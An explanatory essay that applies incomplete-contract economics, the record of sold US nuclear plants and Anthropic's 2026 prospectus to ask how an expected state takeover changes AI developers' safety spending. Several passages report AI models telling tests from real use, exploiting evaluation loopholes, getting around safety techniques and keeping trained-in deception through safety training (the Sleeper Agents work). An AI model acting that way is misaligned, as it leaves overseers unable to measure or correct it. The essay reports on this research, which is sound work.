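# How Expected Nationalization Affects AI Developers' Safety Spending

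## What a state takeover of an AI developer could look like

A handful of private companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and sometimes give them orders. Some executives, officials and researchers expect a government to eventually take control of one or more of them. Long before any takeover, that expectation can affect how much owners and managers decide to spend on keeping their models from doing harm.

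In theory, the prospect of nationalization could lead an AI developer's owners to spend either less or more on safety. Much safety work costs money now and brings benefits years later, through accidents avoided and customers retained. Owners who think the state will have the company by then can expect to keep only part of those benefits, which gives them a reason to spend less (the cut effect). But if officials are more likely to take over a company that looks dangerous, owners who want to keep it have a reason to spend more on safety, at least on the kinds officials can see (the preemption effect). Both effects can operate in the same company at once, and no published study appears to have measured their combined effect. Researchers have theory, the record of other industries whose owners feared expropriation, and scattered observations of AI developers.

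In the sense that matters for safety decisions, a state takes over an AI developer when it gains control of the developer's decisions or models, whether by ownership, seizure or legal compulsion. Nationalization is the narrower case of state ownership. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, formal seizure is only the extreme end of a continuum of state control. The practical questions are who has custody of the models, who may release them, who gets access to them and who makes the final decisions.

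### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its own models, plus the delay it accepts to do so. The most technical part is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on the goals their makers intend and to check that they do. It takes researchers' time, as well as computing power that could otherwise train or run products. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Fortune).

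Staff separately test a model before release to see whether it could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, and managers then decide whether to release it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls and cannot guarantee that they are correct, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. OpenAI sets part of the decision in advance through its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger controls when a model crosses certain thresholds for abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement.

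Safeguards against misuse apply once customers have the model. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and checks on customers' identities. Monitoring means watching what models do after release and inside the company, where they now write much of the code. Safeguards and monitoring overlap in practice. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese state using the company's Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully.

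Security protects the developer's own property, above all the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the possible thieves Anthropic lists range from foreign states to people who take a job at the company under a false identity.

Delaying a release is a safety cost that no invoice records. A developer that holds a finished model back for more testing gives up sales and perhaps its lead. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it can earn from its best models. Anthropic claimed that its model Mythos outdid humans at some hacking tasks, and it released the model only to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software.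 Refused business is a similar cost. Anthropic bars the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it told investors that this has cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

A state takeover would affect these kinds of spending differently. Test suites, classifiers and research methods would pass to the state if the people who understand them stayed. But a new controller could quickly drop a developer's refusal to sell for a certain purpose.

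### Forms of takeover, from mild to full

A state takeover can give the government a company's earnings, control over what the company does, or both.

A minority stake gives the state a share of an AI developer's profits but little control over the company. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which The Cairo Review treats as a precedent for AI companies. The line between a small stake and ordinary industrial support is blurred. According to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026), a grant is not nationalization, but funding in return for shares begins to look like it. How much the existing owners lose depends on the price. If the state takes a tenth of the company at full value, they are no poorer, but if it pays nothing, they lose a tenth of all future profit, including any profit from their earlier safety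 work. From then on, the state also bears a tenth of every new safety cost, so the other owners' incentive to spend more on safety barely changes. The board and managers still decide on safety, though the state would probably have more influence than its votes alone would give it, because it is also the company's regulator and customer.

Compulsory orders, by contrast, shift control of a company without changing who owns its shares, an arrangement TBPN Digest calls "control without equity". The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require contractors to fill its orders first. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to require developers of powerful models to share information with the government, including safety-test results. In 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's account of the Anthropic prospectus, the Department of War (the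 Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) suggested that it could invoke the Act to make the company drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is far from clear that the Act allows this, because filling government orders first is a different duty from rewriting a product's safety rules.

Under such an order, officials make one or more decisions for the company, and the owners keep their profits and control of everything else. The effect on safety spending is therefore uneven. An order to report test results makes testing compulsory, while an order to lift a restriction makes the work done to enforce it worthless. The government can also restrict who uses a model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and that the company took them offline.

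Seizing the controlling shares would go much further. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still hire and fire the directors. In many technology companies it would need far less than half of the economic value, because control isn't proportional to ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls 61 percent of the votes, and a nonprofit holds 26 percent of OpenAI but appoints its whole board.

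Anthropic has taken this separation furthest. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and belongs to a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders. Class T stock lets a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect most of the board. Neither class carries any claim on Anthropic's economic value. Porcaro suggests that a government could seize just these two holdings, probably for much less than Anthropic's market value.

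Ordinary shareholders would keep the same claim on profits, but in a company whose directors answered to the state. The founders and trustees, who now have the final say on safety, would lose everything their shares gave them. State-appointed directors would take over that authority, along with every safety budget and release decision. Porcaro calls the legal approach novel, expects lawsuits and thinks engineers might leave. He also points out that minority shareholders would find it harder to sue a government that kept running the business much as before than one that shut it down.

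Under full state ownership, the government would take over both the developer's profits and control of the company. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so the owners would be paid, but they would earn a return on their past safety work only if the payment reflected it. A president who acted without Congress would face a court challenge, and the obvious precedent is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Cairo Review also describes practical obstacles. The leading developers are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a direct takeover would raise questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust law that no one could settle quickly.

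Under state ownership, officials or managers they appoint would decide all safety questions, but we cannot tell from ownership alone whether they would be more or less cautious. A government has reason to care about harm to the public that a private owner could ignore, but it may also care more than any private owner about staying ahead of a rival state. TBPN Digest mentions a more extreme option, still theoretical, of banning private companies from training the most advanced models, by analogy with the ban on private nuclear weapons. Owners would then keep their shares but lose the business that gave them value.

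Not every state needs to take these steps to control its AI developers. China's government can already steer them through model registration, data rules, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies. The Cairo Review argues that this gives it less reason to seize a developer, and that it has some reason not to, because a nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers. The owner of a Chinese developer may therefore expect state guidance to tighten gradually without the state ever buying the company.

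### Reasons to expect some form of it

The best-known forecast of full government control comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would merge the private laboratories into a single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Other analysts soon replied that the industry was too large, too privately financed and too entangled with the rest of the economy for that. They expected the government to adopt one policy after another until it had the control it wanted, a process they called "soft nationalization". Some readers objected that economic and legal obstacles would matter little if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so the disagreement is largely about how alarmed officials will become.

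By 2026 company heads were discussing nationalization in public. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* collects several remarks from March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and also rejected the military was inviting nationalization. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called that a good point. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wilkins took this to mean that Altman expects nationalization in the long run, but Altman's claim was weaker, since he added that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Karp was criticizing his competitors, and Palantir depends partly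 on military contracts, so his remark is better evidence that the threat had become useful in argument than that he thought nationalization probable.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case only days before. Because the idea has support on both the left and the right, it could outlast a change of president. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than evidence of an immediate plan.

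According to the same essay, government control would probably begin with reporting duties and outside evaluations, then extend to government permission for some training runs and releases, and then to classified development and government priority over computing capacity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed the government or a crisis occurred. The opening steps have happened. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day window in which the government can examine new models before release, and several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect them to use it even though it is officially voluntary. This is the most useful evidence on expectations because it concerns what companies think they must do now.

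Developers have strong grounds to expect orders and conditions, since they have already received both. A state shareholding is a real possibility. The grounds for expecting full ownership are thin. The Cairo Review concludes that the United States is not close to it, and Porcaro thinks that even seizure of control may be unlikely any time soon. Investors seem to agree. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in November 2026, and buyers would probably not pay that much if they thought an uncompensated seizure likely, though they might simply be counting on compensation.

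### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must disclose the main risks to their value, so its prospectus is a natural place to look for expectations of nationalization. Anthropic published its prospectus, called a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages.

Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 lists nationalization among its risks. Nolan, writing in Fortune on the day of publication, put the words "possible nationalization" in the heading of her passage on political risk. Two weeks later, Porcaro wrote that the S-1 "may be missing" the risk that the government could try to seize control of the company at a steep discount. Both could be right if Anthropic warned of nationalization in general terms but left out the cheaper route through the control shares, which is Porcaro's main subject.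 Nolan's heading and Porcaro's tentative claim do not establish whether Anthropic named nationalization outright.

Other wording is better supported. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any advanced AI, even a competitor's, could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its positions on AI safety. If Freedom Bunker's account is accurate, Anthropic also disclosed the Department of War's suggestion about the Defense Production Act. That suggestion is a threat of legal compulsion against a specific safety measure, which makes it a form of takeover in the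 broad sense, whatever the prospectus contains about ownership.

It is unclear how much such passages reveal about what managers expect. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers include a risk factor because omitting it could prove expensive in court, and they attach no probability to it. A sentence on nationalization would show that someone at Anthropic had thought of it, but not that anyone had changed a safety budget as a result.

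## Why safety work is hard to put in a contract or see in a share price

An owner who expects to lose a company may still spend money on improving it if whoever takes control will have to pay for the improvements. If an owner repairs a roof before the state buys the building, a surveyor can inspect the repair and price it. Safety work at an AI developer is much harder to price, because outsiders can rarely tell how good it is.

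Economists study this problem under the name of incomplete contracts. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). The theory starts from the observation that nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might matter about a complicated asset. Some events are impossible to foresee, and some qualities are non-contractible, meaning they are obvious to the people involved but impossible to prove to a judge. The asset's owner decides any question the contract doesn't settle, and Grossman and Hart defined ownership as this residual right to decide.

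The theory matters for investment because people have to invest before they know how such questions will be settled. Suppose an engineer could spend $6 million improving a machine that belongs to someone else, and the improvement would be worth $10 million. She and the owner can't fix a price beforehand, since no court could tell whether she had delivered what she promised. Once she has done the work she can't take it elsewhere, so they bargain. If they split the $10 million equally, she receives $5 million, which is less than she spent, and if she foresees this she won't start. If she owned the machine, she would do the work and keep the whole $10 million.

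### Private prisons and unwritten quality

Whoever has control can also use it to reduce quality. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked whether a state should run its prisons itself or pay a contractor to do it. A contract can fix the number of beds and the size of the cells, but it is much harder to specify how well the guards should be trained or how readily they may use force.

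In their model, the person running the prison can make two kinds of effort, neither of which the parties can write into the contract. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to society. Quality-improving effort, i, produces improvements worth β(i). A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the two split the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. Because the government could replace the manager and keep part of the idea, the two bargain over only a fraction λ of the gain.

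| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | c(e) − b(e) | β(i) |
| Reward to a private owner | c(e) | ½β(i) |
| Reward to a public manager | ½λ[c(e) − b(e)] | ½λβ(i) |

The private owner ignores b(e), the damage that cost cutting does to quality, and so cuts costs too far. The private owner also improves quality too little, because half the gain goes to the government, but the public manager has even less reason to improve it. Whether quality is better under private or public ownership therefore depends on how much damage the cost cutting does and how much the improvements are worth. Hart and his co-authors thought the case for public provision was strongest where cost cutting does serious damage that no contract can prevent, as in maximum-security prisons.

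In one respect, an AI developer's incentives are even weaker than those of the contractor in the prison model. The government is the contractor's customer and pays something for better quality on the public's behalf, but usually nobody pays an AI developer to reduce the chance that its model harms strangers. If the developer skips an experiment that would have reduced this risk, it saves the full cost, just as the contractor does when it cuts costs. This assumes that owners care only about money, which Anthropic's founders would dispute.

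### What happened when US nuclear plants were sold

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) tests whether a stronger profit motive damages safety. From 1999, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the roughly 100 commercial reactors in the United States to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so a utility kept little of what it saved. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept the savings. Hart and his co-authors worried about a similar change in incentives, but most of the sellers were also private companies, so the sales don't show what happens when a state gives up or acquires a plant.

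Hausman compared the sold reactors before and after their sale with unsold reactors over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between plants and trends common to the industry. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

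One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that operating performance rose by about 10 percent with deregulation and consolidation, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. An owner who wanted to sell more electricity had good reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

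It is less clear what the result implies for disasters. Hausman's measures capture fairly common events, and no American reactor had a meltdown in those years, so her data can't show whether the chance of one changed. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept its own inspectors at every plant before and after the sales, so the owners were closely supervised even though they had a stronger incentive to save money. AI developers work under much looser rules. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

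### What a court could check at an AI developer

Suppose a government wants to require a developer to test well whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or a buyer wants to pay for such testing. The contract could list the tests, the pass mark, the hours experts must spend probing the model, and an outside evaluator's right to repeat everything. A court could check all of this from records, but it would have much more trouble judging how hard the testers had tried. A model that fails a task after a careless prompt may succeed with better instructions and tools, and a developer that wants its model to score low on dangerous abilities has little reason to find out.

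Models' behavior during testing also makes safety hard to put in a contract. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Wang and Soni (2026) read a draft of Anthropic's prospectus and report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors its models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A developer could therefore pass every test in the contract and still release a dangerous model without breaching it.

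A research programme on deceptive models would be harder still to put in a contract. In 2023 a journalist for Vox watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describe such a project to colleagues (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove the deception. A contract could fix the number of researchers, their computing power and a date for publishing the results. But Hubinger pointed out that if no deception survived the training, the team wouldn't know whether it was easy to remove or whether they had not tried hard enough to create it. A judge would have little chance of telling whether the team had tried hard enough if the researchers themselves couldn't.

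A contract for safety research cannot specify the findings in advance. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) showed that deceptive behaviour the researchers had deliberately trained into models could persist through standard safety training. The finding was valuable because it was uncertain beforehand. A contract that paid only for reassuring results would have given the researchers a reason not to look for it.

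A delay is easier to verify than tests or research. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the start moved from November to January. A contract could forbid any training run above a certain size before a given date, and the developer's computing records would show whether it had complied.

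However, an outsider couldn't easily check whether the company would otherwise have started in November, since a chip shortage or an unfinished design can also delay a training run. Checking whether the company used the time well would be even harder. Amodei said the delay would allow Anthropic to tighten security and improve alignment, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. That leaves the decision with the company, and a court could not overrule a chief executive who declared himself satisfied.

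The delay may also be the most expensive of these measures. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that has to prove its caution to outsiders may therefore pay for delay when more research would have reduced the danger further.

### Safety that earns money and safety that doesn't

The private return on safety spending is the part of its benefit that goes to the company's owners. Some safety work has a large private return. A business will drop a customer service chatbot that gives bad advice, so the developer earns money by making its model more reliable. Avoiding incidents also saves money. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's new abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's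 *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The same article reports that two customers bring in about a fifth of the company's revenue, so losing the trust of even one of them would be costly.

Other safety work mostly protects people who have no dealings with the company. A classifier that stops a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen could save many lives, but an insurance company that uses the model to sort claims gains almost nothing from it. Shareholders would lose money if an attack were traced to the developer's model, but no more than their shares are worth. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion and the developer was worth $1.4 trillion, shareholders' losses would equal at most about a seventh of the damage. Insurance might not cover the rest. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic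 AI incident.

Rivals also benefit from safety work without paying for it. They can copy a published method for detecting deception. When safety work prevents a serious accident at one company, its rivals avoid the regulation that might have followed, a danger Anthropic mentioned to its investors.

Much safety work benefits both the developer and the public. Protecting model weights from theft preserves a developer's lead over competitors and keeps the model away from hostile governments. Alignment research can make a model follow customers' instructions more faithfully, which helps sales, and can make it less likely to escape human control. An owner interested only in profit would still do some of this work, though less than the public would want. That owner would have little reason to study a failure that might appear only in much more powerful models.

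### A model of the market for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is the best formal treatment of the profitable kind of AI safety. It models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each business then bargains with the supplier over the fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell.

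Tsoy measures safety training by the number of data points, n for the supplier and k for each business. Each business then has a cost per unit of output of

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data. In the main version of the model, the businesses bear the entire cost of accidents, through damaged reputations or fines, and the supplier profits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer product.

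Tsoy finds that competition makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. A business that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. Strong competition can also lower safety investment, because it reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for.

The supplier, on the other hand, may invest too little. Its training helps all the businesses at once, but it collects only part of the benefit through fees. When it charges by subscription and the businesses still do some training of their own, it chooses

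n = (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

In this formula, m is the number of businesses, φ is the supplier's bargaining power (between 0 and 1), and λ and λₚ are the costs of a data point to a business and to the supplier. The best amount for the industry follows the same formula without φ. The supplier therefore invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the best amount, which is a quarter if φ and ρ are both one half. In this range the businesses make up the difference with their own training, so customers get an equally safe product but the industry pays more for it than necessary.

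Tsoy's model has a single supplier and identical businesses, and assumes that the technology doesn't drive any of them out of the market. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more training data. The results therefore concern the safety that customers notice and pay for, and even there the developer can receive only part of the benefit. Harm to strangers would affect the supplier's decision only if someone made the supplier or its customers pay for it. A regulator could do this by raising fines, which would increase b and therefore total investment in safety, but reduce profits.

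Tsoy also assumes that the supplier keeps its company permanently. An owner who expected nationalization would have to multiply that partial return by the probability of still owning the company when the return arrives.

### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

If investors could see that safety work raised a company's value, one would expect to find that work in the company's accounts. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Reports on the public version that followed in October describe revenue and computing contracts in detail but mention no safety figure either. The company does measure at least part of its safety work, since it had published an estimate of the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one week of July.

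Accounting rules help explain why safety work is hard to see in a share price. American companies generally have to record research as an expense in the year they pay for it, and they don't have to disclose how much of it concerned safety. If a company spent three years developing a successful alignment method, the method would not appear on its balance sheet, and investors would see only lower profits for those years.

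Anthropic describes safety to investors mainly as a cost. It called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned that its directors' duty to pursue a public benefit may conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

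Anthropic's prospectus also presents safety as a source of value, but in much more general terms. The company told investors it believes that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", the company's name for its aim of developing AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it may not achieve that purpose.

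Some of this imbalance arises because a company can be sued over its prospectus for promising a benefit as well as for leaving out a risk. The document may also be biased in the opposite direction. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business. He also concluded from the text that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. About a month later, Anthropic postponed its next model on its own, so the wording of a prospectus is a poor guide to what managers will do.

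### What share prices can and cannot show

Economists often use event studies to measure how investors judge news. They estimate how a share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relation to the market, and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. Event studies in other industries have shown that investors punish some failures. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021), found significant losses for shareholders when attackers took customers' financial data. Such failures hurt customers directly, so preventing them is the kind of safety work that has a private return.

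Nobody seems to have published an event study of an AI developer's safety decisions. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares before 19 November 2026, and AI models are one of several businesses at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement, but investors were also reacting to Microsoft's new AI search engine.

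On 30 November, Anthropic announced a costly safety measure, a six-week delay to the release of its next AI model. Its shares opened roughly 7 percent higher, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. The Nasdaq gained only 1.45 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A naive calculation would subtract the market's rise and attribute the remaining 14 points to the delay. With the company worth around $1.4 trillion, that would value the delay at well above $150 billion.

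That conclusion would be wrong, or at least unsupported, because too much else happened at once. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement on the subject. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed most of the rise to the rumours. The German investors' note *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) adds speculation about strong November revenue and notes that the shares joined the global MSCI indices at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy its members regardless of those companies' safety policies.

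The delay may not have been news. Anthropic had already said in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. If this was the same delay, investors had known about part of it for at least eleven days. Anthropic's shares had also traded for only six days before the announcement, which left little data for estimating their normal movement. In that time they had fallen as low as $73.85, and on the last day they rose almost 11 percent.

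The share price is therefore consistent with investors welcoming the delay, ignoring it, or disliking it but caring more about encryption. It shows at most that any loss they attributed to the delay was smaller than the gains from everything else.

Analysts' valuations are a little more informative, since analysts list what they count. In June 2026 the financial data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 points, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus appeared. Its analysts wanted to know whether the founders would keep control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would survive. They were scoring who would make decisions about the company, which a lawyer can read in its charter, and did not count the quality of its safety research. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to serve the public might lead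 some investors to value its shares less.

### The case that trust sells

All this may well underrate the private return on safety. Large companies let AI systems read confidential documents and act on their behalf, so they want a supplier whose models behave predictably. A Fortune profile called Anthropic "the AI company for business" and headed one part "Safety leads to sales". WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1,300 percent in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its shares sold for more than the company had planned to ask and ended their first day 17 percent higher. A reputation for caution clearly hasn't prevented Anthropic from growing.

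It's unclear whether that reputation caused the growth. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and revenue. thezvi attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and partly to problems over how long it keeps users' data. Worries about data retention are a matter of trust, and they suggest that customers respond when a supplier's conduct affects them, but they don't show that customers would pay more for a model because it was less likely to help someone attack a third party.

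Employees may do more than customers to tie a developer's profits to public safety. A developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere, and some of them care about public safety for its own sake. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors. If a company loses its best staff by neglecting such dangers, its owners have a financial reason to take them seriously even when no customer will pay for safety.

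## How an expected takeover can cut safety spending

The prospect of a takeover further reduces the owners' private return on safety work. How much they cut spending depends on how likely they think a takeover is and whether the state would pay them for the work. A small model helps estimate the size of the cut and which kinds of work it affects.

### The owners' decision

Suppose a company's owners choose to spend an amount s on safety this year. The state then either takes over the company, with probability p, or leaves it alone. The company is worth V(s) to its owners if it stays independent, and they receive compensation C(s) if the state takes it. Both amounts may depend on s. Takeover here means full state ownership, since milder forms leave the owners with most of V(s).

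Owners who care only about their average financial outcome choose s to maximize

(1 − p)V(s) + pC(s) − s

They should keep spending as long as another dollar on safety raises the first two terms by more than a dollar. They stop where

(1 − p)V′(s) + pC′(s) = 1

V′(s) is how much one more dollar of safety spending adds to the value of the independent company, and C′(s) is how much it adds to the compensation. V′(s) falls as s grows because the owners do the most profitable safety work first.

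If there is no chance of a takeover, the owners spend on safety until V′(s) = 1. They do the same if the state would pay exactly what the safety work is worth to the independent company, because p then drops out of the equation. But if the state ignores safety when it sets the compensation, C′(s) is zero, and the owners will spend an extra dollar only if it adds at least 1/(1 − p) dollars to the company's value. With a 30 percent chance of takeover, that is $1.43.

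The total compensation doesn't affect this decision. Owners would still cut safety spending before a takeover even if the state paid them far more than the company was worth, as long as the payment didn't depend on that spending.

In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, the independent company is worth V(s) = V₀ + 2√s, where V₀ is its value with no safety work, and compensation does not depend on safety spending. Then V′(s) = 1/√s. With p = 0, the owners spend $1 billion on safety. With p = 0.3, they spend until 0.7/√s = 1, which gives $0.49 billion. The cut saves them $0.51 billion. It lowers the value of the independent company by $0.6 billion, but they have only a 70 percent chance of still owning it, so their expected loss is $0.42 billion.

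A 30 percent risk halves spending in this example because of the square root in V(s). If V(s) were V₀ + ln s, the owners would still spend $1 billion without a takeover risk, but a 30 percent risk would reduce that to $0.7 billion. The logarithm suits a developer that could hardly operate without some safety work but gains little from adding more.

| Chance of takeover | Spending if V = V₀ + 2√s | Spending if V = V₀ + ln s |
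|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 5 percent | $0.90 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 10 percent | $0.81 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 30 percent | $0.49 billion | $0.70 billion |
| 50 percent | $0.25 billion | $0.50 billion |

There is little reason to expect full state ownership in the United States, so owners' beliefs are probably closer to the 5 percent row than to the 30 percent row. Outsiders would find it very hard to notice a cut of 5 or 10 percent at a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

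Shareholders who plan to sell before any takeover still bear the risk, because a buyer who knows about it will pay only (1 − p)V(s) + pC(s). If the buyer can't judge the company's safety work, the price won't reflect that work, and the seller has even less reason to pay for it.

The model treats p as fixed, regardless of how the company behaves. This is a strong assumption, and owners who think good conduct might prevent a takeover would reason differently. It is reasonable, though, if a government would take over the company for military reasons or because a rival state had pulled ahead.

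### Which safety work the cut falls on

V(s) includes only money that reaches the owners. Owners who care only about profit wouldn't pay for work that protects only strangers, even if they were sure of keeping the company, so an expected takeover can't reduce their spending on it.

Suppose a developer is considering three safety projects that cost $100 million each, and there is a 30 percent chance that the government will take over the company without compensation. Better protection of the model weights would add $300 million to the value of the independent company. The expected value of this project to the owners is $210 million, so they pay for it. A research programme to make the next generation of models more reliable would add $130 million. The owners would pay for it if there were no risk of a takeover, but the risk reduces its expected value to $91 million, so they drop it. A study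 of a failure that might appear only in much more powerful models would add $20 million, so the owners would reject it even without the risk.

The takeover risk therefore changes the owners' decision only about the reliability programme, which was profitable, but not by much. The work that mostly protects strangers was never in the budget. Dropping the reliability programme could still harm the public, because making models more reliable for customers may also make them less likely to escape human control. The public could lose far more than the $30 million in profit that the owners give up.

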